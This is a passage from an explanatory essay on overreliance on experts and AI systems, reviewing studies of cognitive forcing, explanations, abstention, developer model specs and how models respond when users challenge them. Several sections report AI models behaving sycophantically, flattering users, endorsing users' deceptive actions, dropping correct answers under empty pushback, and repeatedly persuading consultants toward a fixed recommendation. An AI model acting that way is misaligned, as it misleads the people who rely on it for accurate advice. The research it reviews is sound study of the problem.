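The increases in belief in true articles in the second and fourth experiments could be due to chance. Belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones when people searched before judging, but less when they searched to reconsider an opinion.

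The overall effect of searching depends on which claims people check. If 90 of every 100 articles are true, the figures from the third experiment imply that searching leads people to accept about four more true articles and less than one more false one. But people are probably most likely to check claims that look dubious, and for those claims, searching leads them to accept more false articles for each additional true one.

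Aslett and colleagues attribute much of the harm to "data voids", topics on which search engines find little credible material. One false article predicted an "engineered famine". Searches containing this phrase returned at least one unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did. People who pasted in a false article's headline or web address were also much more likely to find unreliable sites than people who wrote their own search terms.

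This explanation is plausible, but Aslett and colleagues did not assign people to good or bad search results, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed. People whose results came only from very reliable sites were neither more nor less likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched.

Searching had better results in other research. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found that 104 participants gave misleading videos less credibility after an internet search, with the average rating of the content falling from 2.2 to 1.9. Reliable corrections may have been easier to find for those videos than for the articles that Aslett and colleagues chose.

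None of this directly tests what happens when people search to check an expert. Participants in the five experiments started with a news article and tended to believe it more after searching. If they had started with sound medical advice, searching might have strengthened their belief in that too. But the experiments do show that searching is a poor way for many people to tell true claims from false ones. Nieman Lab adds that ideas can feel especially convincing to people who think they discovered them. If so, a person who does bad research may end up more confident than if she had believed a friend.

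Rejecting sound expert advice can do great harm. Around 2000, South African President Thabo Mbeki took seriously the claims of a few dissident scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS, and his government delayed providing antiretroviral drugs. Harvard researchers estimated in 2008 that more than 330,000 people died as a result. Mill would have defended the dissidents' right to speak, and reasonably so, but that right didn't oblige the government to act on their claims. The scientific community had already examined their arguments and found them wrong, and Mbeki, who had no medical training, was badly placed to decide otherwise.

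### When challenge helps

Whether people should be encouraged to challenge experts therefore depends on who is challenging and what happens next. Five conditions seem to matter, though no experiment has tested them together.

The best-supported condition is that the challenger should know something relevant. Nurses resisted orders to give an overdose far more often when they knew the drug, and groups chose better candidates when disagreement brought out facts that only one member had. A patient who reports a symptom or an allergy meets this condition.

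Challenging an expert also has to be easy and safe. Hofling's nurses expected trouble from doctors if they refused an order, and Milgram's volunteers defied the experimenter much more often after others had done so. Training people to speak up probably works badly where senior people punish those who do. The time a challenge takes from the expert matters too. Another ten minutes of argument is worthwhile if it leads to a better appointment, but it could be fatal in an emergency.

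The expert must be able to answer a challenge with real reasons, which we can call answerability. The captain at Tenerife gave his engineer only an emphatic assurance. If the engineer had asked how he knew the runway was clear, the captain could not have cited any message from the tower or the other crew saying so, and having no good answer might have stopped him. A layperson can't always tell a real reason from an impressive one, so this condition protects her most when a colleague of the expert is listening or when she can check the reason herself.

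A good answer is of little use, though, if the expert gives way regardless. Experts should change course only for good reasons. In the study by Kravitz and colleagues, doctors seem to have done the right thing when a patient with symptoms of depression asked about medicine, but many also gave in to a request for an advertised brand. A doctor who agrees with whatever a patient proposes protects the patient no better than one who never listens, and may be harder to recognise as a bad doctor because the consultation is pleasant.

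Finally, someone has to be accountable for the result. An airline captain who hears an objection still has to make the decision and answer for it, so he has a reason to take a sound objection seriously and to reject a bad one, even if giving in would end the argument. The evidence for this condition is less direct, although Skitka and colleagues found that people followed a faulty automated aid less often when they had to account for their accuracy. Accountability can also discourage challenge if blame is misplaced. A nurse who knows she will be in trouble for delaying treatment, while the doctor will be blamed for a wrong dose, has good reason to keep her doubts to herself.

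## Which changes to AI systems reduce overreliance?

Several changes to AI systems make people accept fewer wrong answers, but most also make people reject more right ones, so final decisions are often no more accurate than before. The most promising changes show users information about the particular answer, such as how likely it is to be wrong or what evidence supports it.

Unlike encouraging people to challenge what they're told, changing the system can help those who haven't noticed anything wrong, as many of Hofling's nurses hadn't. If the nurses had first had to enter the maximum dose on a form, they might have noticed the problem. AI users often don't notice problems either. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people short of time or attention may accept a model's output without checking it.

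### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes users think before they see or accept AI advice. Medicine and aviation already used similar methods, such as checklists and pauses in which a doctor must name an alternative diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing with people receiving AI advice. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

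Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, the first group followed it in 64% of answers and the second group in 48%. On a stricter measure, which also counted the choice of replacement, the rates were 30% and 26%, a difference that could easily be chance.

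The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient. The figures for right advice are not in the paper but can be approximated from the other two rows.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing raised scores by 19 points on the meals the AI got wrong and lowered them by about 5 points on the meals it got right. The AI got three times as many meals right as wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out, and Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable difference in overall performance. Even with forcing, people shown a wrong suggestion did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing would be more valuable where following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice, as it did for Wu.

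Later tests have been less encouraging. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition, so forcing may help them least, even though they are more likely to overrely on AI.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer work. The 214 participants reviewed AI-written drafts together with the AI's plan for producing them, and three of the five drafts contained planted errors. Before judging the drafts, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step were changed, some did both, and some did neither.

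Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but as it stands, their experiment is weak evidence for forcing. The group with those questions accepted significantly fewer flawed drafts than the group with the what-if questions, but not significantly fewer than the group with no questions. The regression links the assumption questions to less accurate judgments than no questions, although the raw averages show the opposite. It also indicates that participants were more accurate on the flawed drafts than on the sound ones, which again contradicts the averages, so the outcome may have been coded backwards.

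People seem to defer more to an AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research that found this effect in both laypeople and clinicians. Physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first. Asking users for their own answer first takes little effort and gives them an opinion to compare with the system's, though it doesn't tell them which is right.

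### Why explanations can make wrong answers more convincing

An explanation helps people catch an error only if they can see what is wrong with the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues found this in five studies with 731 participants, most of whom worked with mazes. Anyone can see whether a suggested path runs through a wall, which takes less effort than solving a hard maze. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. Few medical or legal explanations meet that condition for a layperson.

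When people can't check an explanation, they may take the fact that the system gave one as a sign that it is competent. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that people performed no better with the AI's prediction and an explanation than with the prediction alone. It also cites a finding by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that people who could see how a model reached its prediction were less likely to notice its large errors, perhaps because they studied the model's reasoning instead of the case.

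The form of an explanation can matter even to experts. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

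Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. Those who saw the single diagnosis or the list weren't reliably better than the control group. Radiologists who saw the list also copied errors much more often. When its top diagnosis was wrong, they gave the same diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the justification was sound. With the single diagnosis, the range was 25% to 31%. The list's result is surprising because doctors use lists of alternatives to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early.

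Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors find errors in it. Their figures don't clearly support this, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when given step-by-step reasoning, about as often as when given a single diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%) or put one at the top of a list (65%). The benefit of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for these differences in accuracy, but disappeared when the comparison was limited to cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Each format had only four to seven wrong diagnoses, so a few unusual cases could have made a large difference.

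### Showing where the advice comes from

Mishra and colleagues tested whether people judge AI advice better when they can also see the AI's verdict from each type of information. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The advice came from GPT-5.1, which assessed each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone, and from both together. Every participant saw the combined verdict, and some also saw the separate verdicts, written explanations, or both. Each person judged 16 cars, which the researchers chose so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time.

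| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference (points) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts added | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 | 63.1% |
| Explanation added | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations added | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

Participants made the most correct decisions with the fullest interface because it made them follow the AI more often. Compared with the plainest interface, they followed right advice 9.6 percentage points more often and wrong advice 8.4 points more often. The change for right advice was statistically clear, but the change for wrong advice across all four groups could be due to chance. Either way, participants became little or no better at telling right advice from wrong.

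Participants rejected the AI's verdict in 30.5% of all decisions. They rejected a right verdict in 20.8% of decisions and a wrong one in 9.7%, so rejecting the verdict caused an error about twice as often as it prevented one. They were more likely to reject a wrong verdict (about 39%) than a right one (about 28%), but right verdicts were three times as common. Someone who followed the AI every time would have been right on 75% of the cars, more than any of the four groups.

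The plainest interface was the best only if judged by how people handled wrong advice. Adding the separate verdicts cut the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 41.9% to 35.8%, because people took agreement between the photographs and the specifications as confirmation. For cars on which the two agreed, showing the separate verdicts raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80%, but cut the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25%. When the two disagreed, showing the verdicts made almost no difference.

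The researchers made the AI equally accurate whether or not its two assessments agreed, so agreement gave participants no reason to be more confident. Outside the experiment, agreement might be evidence of accuracy, but weaker evidence than it appears, because both assessments come from the same model and could share its mistakes. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict and telling users what a conflict implies about the system's reliability. This would work only if conflicts predicted errors.

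### Evidence without a verdict

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed that AI systems present evidence for and against each possible answer and leave the choice to the user, instead of recommending an answer and explaining it. In a 2024 test by Le, Miller and colleagues, people made more accurate decisions with this approach than when the system recommended an answer. The approach also reduced overreliance, with only a small increase in underreliance.

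In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to review an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, with two source documents one click away. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used the documents less when they also had a written explanation. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while people who trusted it less tended to use the evidence.

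In the trial run, the first participants had unlimited time and only had to say whether a claim was true. They often read the documents and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues then added a time limit and asked participants whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. These changes made sense for a study of AI advice, but the earlier behavior suggests that people with time and short, relevant documents may hardly need the AI's verdict.

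Evidence seems to reduce overreliance less when users have to make an effort to see it. In earlier work that Warren and colleagues describe, people clicked on a chatbot's sources only 22% to 28% of the time. The sources were still associated with less overreliance, but this may have been because their names looked credible. A chatbot could save users the click by quoting the few relevant sentences, but users would then have to trust it to choose the right ones.

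Si and colleagues had 80 people check factual claims with either retrieved passages or a language model's explanation. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Those with the explanation were faster, but they overrelied on it when it was wrong. Showing both was no better than showing the passages alone. Wu might similarly have done better with a photograph of the fomesafen label than with a complete spraying plan, provided he took the time to read the label.

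### Stated uncertainty and warnings

A warning that appears on every answer can't help a user tell which answers are wrong. At best, it makes her warier of all of them, so she also rejects some right ones. The small print in Wu's app didn't make him warier, because he never noticed it.

In a 2025 study of 400 people, Bo, Wan and Anderson compared a disclaimer, highlighting of the uncertain parts of an answer, and advice that left users to work out the answer themselves. Participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures. The measures reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, and in some cases people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice.

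Disclaimers have also become rarer. Sharma and colleagues found them in about 26% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and about 1% in 2025. This decline may matter less than it seems to, because users can learn to skip a disclaimer that appears with good and bad advice alike.

Expressions of uncertainty are more useful when they vary with the answer. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. People relied less on AI answers that began "I'm not sure, but...", and this wording made their own answers more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

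Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved. People also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which most of the other measures don't achieve.

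Designers can show users how accurate a system usually is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, gives physicians a baseline figure for the model's accuracy and a colour showing its confidence in each case. A physician who learns that a model is right 80% of the time has a reasonable starting point, and can use the colour to judge when to depart from it. But marking a wrong diagnosis green, for high confidence, could be worse than showing no colour, so a hospital should first check how often the model's green diagnoses are wrong.

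### Systems that decline to answer

An AI system can abstain, or decline to answer, when it is too uncertain. OpenAI researchers argued in 2025 that language models guess too often because most tests give no credit for abstaining. They compared two OpenAI models on short factual questions. One abstained on 52% of them and got 26% wrong, while the other abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. The second still answered slightly more questions correctly (24% versus 22%), so a ranking based on accuracy alone would have put it first.

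Abstention improves final decisions only if users do better without the system's answers to the questions it declines. Suppose a system that would get 80 of 100 questions right declines to answer 20, half of which it would have got wrong. It now gets 70 of the remaining 80 right. A user who accepts all its answers will get more questions right than before only if she can find the right answer to more than 10 of the other 20 some other way. Wu probably could have found the right answer, since he could have asked an agricultural technician.

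When an AI withholds some of its advice, people may also respond differently to the advice it still gives. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people eight financial decisions and an AI adviser, and analysed data from 455 participants. For about half of them, the adviser withheld its advice on two of the first six decisions, chosen at random. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's recommendation on the last two decisions.

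| | Adviser always answered | Adviser sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Self-rated experts seem to have grown tired of evaluating advice. Those who got advice every time became less willing to accept it when their own first answers were poor, while those who had a break did not. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this 15-point difference to mental effort, but they estimate that effort explains only about 2 of those points. The small fall among everyone else could be due to chance.

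The adviser's recommendations were always good, so the experiment shows that abstention can reduce underreliance among people who think they know better. It doesn't show whether people who have seen a system abstain become too ready to believe its answers. This is a danger because a user may reasonably assume that a system that sometimes abstains would have abstained again if its answer were uncertain.

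### Systems that question the user or argue the other side

A chatbot can also ask questions instead of giving answers. In 2023 Danry and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether the reasons given for socially divisive claims supported those claims. Participants spotted bad logic more often when the AI phrased its point as a question than when it told them what was wrong. The questions still directed them to the weak point, however, so a system that analyzed the logic incorrectly would ask misleading questions.

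Showing people opposing arguments has had mixed results. Si and colleagues found that arguments for and against each claim reduced overreliance on a language model, but people did no better overall than with retrieved passages. According to Mishra and colleagues, Lu and colleagues found that a second opinion disagreeing with an AI system made people rely on the system less, whether or not the system was right. A second opinion that always disagrees would therefore reduce reliance on correct answers too, as a permanent warning does.

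An experiment that Chiang and colleagues published in 2024 had better results. Groups made decisions with an AI recommendation while a language model acted as devil's advocate. When the model argued against the recommendation, it showed promise in helping groups rely on the AI more appropriately, usually without substantially increasing their workload. Nemeth found that people learn less from an appointed dissenter than from a sincere one, but an AI devil's advocate may still raise a consideration that everyone in the group has missed.

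In a full debate, an opponent answers each argument the user hears. In 2024 Khan and colleagues had two language models defend opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without the debate. That result is far more encouraging than Jones and colleagues' finding that, without feedback, models arguing for wrong answers were about as persuasive as models arguing for right ones. In a debate, an equally capable model argues against the wrong answer. Verified quotations also give the judge evidence she can rely on, though many real questions have no text that settles them.

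Questions and counterarguments can do harm when they go to people who already trust the AI too little. Mishra and colleagues' participants would have gained from following the AI more often, so a devil's advocate that only made them warier would have led to worse decisions. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* proposes that AI systems estimate how much a user overtrusts them and respond accordingly. A system could make this estimate by comparing the user's record with its own on questions that have since been settled. But a chatbot rarely gets feedback on whether its advice was right, so it would usually have to guess.

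### What developers ask of their models

Interface designers decide when an answer appears, and developers influence its content. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic released a long new version of its constitution in January 2026, and OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since 2024. The table compares the January 2026 constitution with the late 2025 version of the Model Spec.

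| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Claude should be as confident as the evidence warrants, and admit when it doesn't know | The assistant should mention uncertainty that should affect what the user does, and giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one |
| Flattery | Claude should not be sycophantic, or give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy | The assistant should not flatter users or change the facts to suit how they phrase a question |
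| Dependence | Claude should not encourage reliance that the user would reject on reflection | The assistant should support users' ties to other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance |
| The user's own reasoning | Claude should encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views | The assistant should have no agenda of its own and should help users reach their own decisions |

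Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to behave in much the same way. Anthropic explains more of its reasons, including the concern that a model talking to so many people could have an outsized influence on what society believes. OpenAI relies more on sample conversations with good and bad replies, which makes it easier to test whether a model complies.

Anthropic's test for dependence sensibly allows a model to write code for someone who doesn't want to learn how. But people can also approve of relying on a source because they overestimate how good it is, as Wu presumably would have with his app for spraying plans until his sesame died. The test therefore protects people only if the model also follows the rule on uncertainty.

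Neither document guarantees the conduct it describes. In 2025, Ahmed and colleagues checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 of the developers' own published statements and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. They used language models as judges, which may share the faults of the models they judge. Also in 2025, Sturgeon and colleagues measured whether AI assistants support users' control over their own decisions, for instance by encouraging them to learn. They found low to moderate support. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding attempts to manipulate users' values.

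Flattery was also common. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5% for an earlier model, but OpenAI wrote and scored the test itself. All of these models have since been superseded, and their successors may do better or worse.

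### Why companies may avoid friction

A company that makes its product slower or less agreeable risks losing users to one that doesn't. In experiments with 1,604 people, Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering model more, and were more willing to use it again. Buçinca and colleagues found that the more people liked a system, the worse they did when its advice was wrong. A company that judged these designs by user ratings would tend to choose the ones that leave people most exposed to the system's errors.

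OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that praised users extravagantly. It withdrew the update within days. The company later said that it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that this had probably weakened its safeguards against sycophancy. Its tests with users had looked good, and it released the update even though some of its expert testers had felt that something was off.

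Removing a popular model can also upset its users. According to Bye and Kuhlmann, OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users and caused a public backlash.

Commercial pressure sometimes favours AI tools that make users check answers over tools that flatter them. A law firm that has been sanctioned for invented citations has good reason to pay for a tool that makes its lawyers open each source, and Air Canada had to compensate a customer for its chatbot's mistake. Such checks are probably easiest to sell when errors harm the buyer, and harder when they harm the user, because she may never learn that an answer was wrong.

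### Is it paternalistic?

Some users may want a quick answer, know it could be wrong, and resent having to wait 30 seconds or answer a chatbot's questions first. They might reasonably object to a company deciding how much thought they should give to something like their holiday plans.

Bye and Kuhlmann make a related complaint about policies that treat people who relate to chatbots as naive. When users disagree, they say, institutions take this as further proof that the users are confused. The harm falls heavily on neurodivergent people, isolated people and people in crisis, some of whom know what a chatbot is and find it useful anyway. They report that after China prohibited engineering emotional dependence in 2026, major platforms removed companion functions altogether, cutting millions of users off from their past conversations.

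This is a serious objection to blunt rules about relationships with chatbots, but it applies less well to most measures against overreliance. Bye and Kuhlmann themselves distinguish between warning people about how a system behaves and correcting how they interpret their own experience. Telling a user that a model is wrong in 30% of cases like hers does the first, giving her information and leaving the decision to her. It is no more paternalistic for a chatbot to be candid about uncertainty and refuse to flatter than it is for a doctor.

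Forced delays and compulsory questions are harder to justify because they burden users who didn't ask for them. Every interface steers people, even one with a single "accept" button, but that doesn't show that more friction is better. A company could let users turn the friction off for low-risk questions, and could test whether people who have tried it want to keep it. The objection is much weaker when somebody else bears the risk. A radiologist may find it tedious to record her own reading before seeing the AI's, but she has no right to put her patient at risk by skipping that step.

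### The EU's provision on automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely on AI output automatically or too much. It covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and medicine. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this bias, understand the systems' limitations, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

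The Act doesn't require a provider to show that people catch errors. Once the rules for high-risk systems take effect, a provider might try to comply with a warning and a training module, but Bo and colleagues' results suggest that these would do little to help staff tell good advice from bad. A regulator could ask for better evidence from a test that counts how many wrong recommendations staff accept, and how many right ones they reject, when they review cases with planted errors.

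Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. This is a form of cognitive forcing, and it will work best if the second person doesn't know what the first decided. An ordinary chatbot that advises a farmer on herbicides would probably not count as high-risk, so neither rule would have helped Wu even if he had lived in Europe.

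## Does challenging an AI system work as challenging an expert does?

Lackey argues that experts must be able to answer questions about what they tell people. In one of her examples, an oncologist named Matilda can't. Scans for her patient Derek arrive on her day off, and Nancy, a very competent colleague, reads them. Before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then correctly tells Derek that he has pancreatic cancer.

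Lackey accepts that Matilda can know this, since Nancy is reliable, but thinks Matilda shouldn't state it flatly as an expert, because she would have nothing to say if Derek asked what the scans showed or whether they could mean something else. Matilda's knowledge comes entirely from Nancy, and she knows almost nothing more about the matter. She could have avoided the problem by telling Derek that Nancy had read the scans and arranging for him to speak to Nancy.

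Lackey thinks the case counts against treating experts as authorities, since an authority could answer any challenge with "Because I said so". The case also matters to Derek practically, because if Nancy had looked at another patient's scans by mistake, his questions to her might expose the error, while his questions to Matilda could not.

A chatbot has the opposite problem from Matilda's. It can answer any question about its diagnosis, whether or not it has good grounds. Challenging a chatbot is therefore easier than challenging a doctor, but the response is often a poorer guide to whether the original answer was right. Five conditions seem to make challenges useful among people. AI systems clearly do better than people on only one of them, the ease and safety of challenging.

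### Asking costs almost nothing

Hofling's nurses expected trouble if they questioned a doctor. A chatbot's user can challenge it at any hour, as often as she likes, without risking her job, and she is unlikely to get a hostile reply. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Riyadh Alnasser and colleagues tested 14 models on 2,310 scenarios in which a simulated user asked a question and then challenged the answer, in terms that ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Only 2.3% of the 32,340 replies openly resisted the user.

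This advantage should last, because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is. But it also makes a challenge less informative. A nurse who questions a surgeon in front of colleagues takes a risk, so the surgeon can infer that she is fairly sure of herself. Someone who types "Are you sure?" risks nothing and may only be curious, so the question is very weak evidence that the model's answer is wrong.

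A long argument can also wear people down. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. When the consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised and flattered them but still recommended the same brand. One of the researchers, Steven Randazzo, thinks some users accept the output because it persuades them and others because they are tired of arguing.

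Downes, who writes about educational technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business case may have no correct answer. The second objection is more serious, because a human consultant who keeps defending a reasonable recommendation against repeated questions isn't doing anything wrong. According to Walsh, GPT-4 also defended wrong suggestions, but we would need a task with a clear answer to know how often.

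### Giving way for good reasons and bad ones

When challenged, experts should change their minds only if they have good reason to. Alnasser and colleagues found that models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, abandoned it in 15%, and substituted a different one in 1.5%. The rate of abandonment varied widely between models, from 0.8% of replies for GPT-5.2 to 40% for DeepSeek 7B, a small open model. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen 2.5 7B, another small model, abandoned its claims in about 1.8% of replies.

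Alnasser and colleagues did not assess whether a model was right to hold its position or to yield, so GPT-5.2's 0.8% could reflect either firmness or stubbornness. Factual questions are a partial exception, because a separate check found that about 96% of first answers to them were correct, so holding firm was nearly always right. But almost three quarters of the scenarios asked for explanations or advice, which had no single correct answer to check against. The challenges were also templates, so they could not include a fact about the particular case, as a good challenge to a doctor usually does.

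The tone of a reply is a bad guide to whether the model has changed its answer. Models apologised to, praised or agreed with the user in 85% of replies. A third of replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim, compared with 68% of replies without an apology. Someone who reads "I apologise, you raise a good point" and skims the rest may wrongly think the model has changed its answer.

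*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) suggests that readers often miss a correction. Seven models received requests containing a false statement, for example from a student who wanted search terms for an exam topic she had misunderstood. The models objected to the falsehood in about 65% of replies, but the replies averaged 47 lines and the objection took up only two or three. In an experiment, 300 people rated false statements before and after reading such replies. Among English speakers, 29% of the final ratings classed the statement as inaccurate when the reply corrected it only indirectly (by calling it an oversimplification, say), and only 47% did when the reply refuted it explicitly. This is probably partly because the participants were looking for search terms and not checking facts, but students do the same.

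Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Most research on it has counted how often models abandon correct answers. In 2023 Laban and colleagues found that models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when the user asked if they were sure, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to training on human ratings, because people often rate agreement above accuracy.

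In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed only between 4% and 11% of answers, but a false counterclaim changed between 15% and 34%. Even o3, the OpenAI reasoning model that performed best in single exchanges, gave up correct judgments in 18% of trials. The two sets of results come from different tests, so they don't establish that models have become more resistant to challenge.

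A test that counts only abandoned right answers would give a perfect score to a model that never changed an answer, even a wrong one. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) therefore measured changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and Lee told each one, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply before giving a final answer. The table shows some of the results. MMLU is a set of exam questions in many subjects, ARC consists of school science questions, and a token is a word or part of a word.

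| Model and questions | Longest reply | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
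| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

The losses of 1.3 and 1.2 points could be due to chance, but the two gains are statistically clear. Lee's challenge contained no information, yet it helped the Qwen models when they had room to work through the question again.

Whether such a challenge helps on average depends on the model's initial accuracy. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of right answers the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects. The change in accuracy is (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*, so the challenge helps only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). Qwen3-4B with long replies started at 66%, below its threshold of about 76%, so the challenge raised its accuracy. OLMo-2-7B started above its threshold of 74%, so its accuracy fell slightly.

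If a model were right 95% of the time but abandoned right and wrong answers at the same rates as Qwen3-4B, challenging every answer would correct about 2 answers in 100 and ruin about 13, leaving it right 84% of the time. To break even, it could abandon no more than about 2.3% of its right answers. Empty challenges therefore do more harm as models become more accurate, unless the models also become much firmer. More accurate models may well be firmer, but Lee tested none with more than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest commercial models are far bigger.

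A user doesn't know whether the first answer was right, so she has to judge from how the model responds to a challenge. In 1,000 questions, Qwen3-4B with long replies corrected about 147 wrong answers and replaced about 90 right answers with wrong ones. When it changed its answer, the new one was right at most 62% of the time, and when it kept its answer, it was right at least 75% of the time. Keeping an answer was thus some evidence that it was right, while changing it was mainly a sign that the question was hard for the model.

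*Not One Belief* (2026) reported less encouraging results than Lee's: empty challenges made models abandon right answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. The paper studied conversational question answering, and the type of question may explain the difference. Thinking again can help with a problem one can work out, but it helps less with a date one either remembers or doesn't.

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models switched answers more often when their first answer had been wrong, and that reasoning before answering protected right answers more than wrong ones. But when users claimed authority for their view, models deferred more often whether or not their first answer had been right. A patient who falsely says she is a nurse may therefore get more agreement and worse advice.

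Current models meet this condition unreliably. Doctors do too, and many prescribed an antidepressant to Kravitz's actors because the actors asked for a brand by name. The large differences between models of similar size suggest that training can make them more reliable, but it would be easy to overdo. When Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to stop it abandoning right answers, the share it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model answered without reasoning in that test. When it can reason, it may be easier to stop it abandoning right answers without also stopping it correcting wrong ones.

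### One challenge that helps and one that harms

Suppose a woman with a dental infection asks a chatbot how dentists usually treat it, and the chatbot suggests amoxicillin. She replies that she got a rash from penicillin as a child and asks whether that matters. The chatbot says that amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, withdraws its suggestion, and tells her to mention the rash to her dentist.

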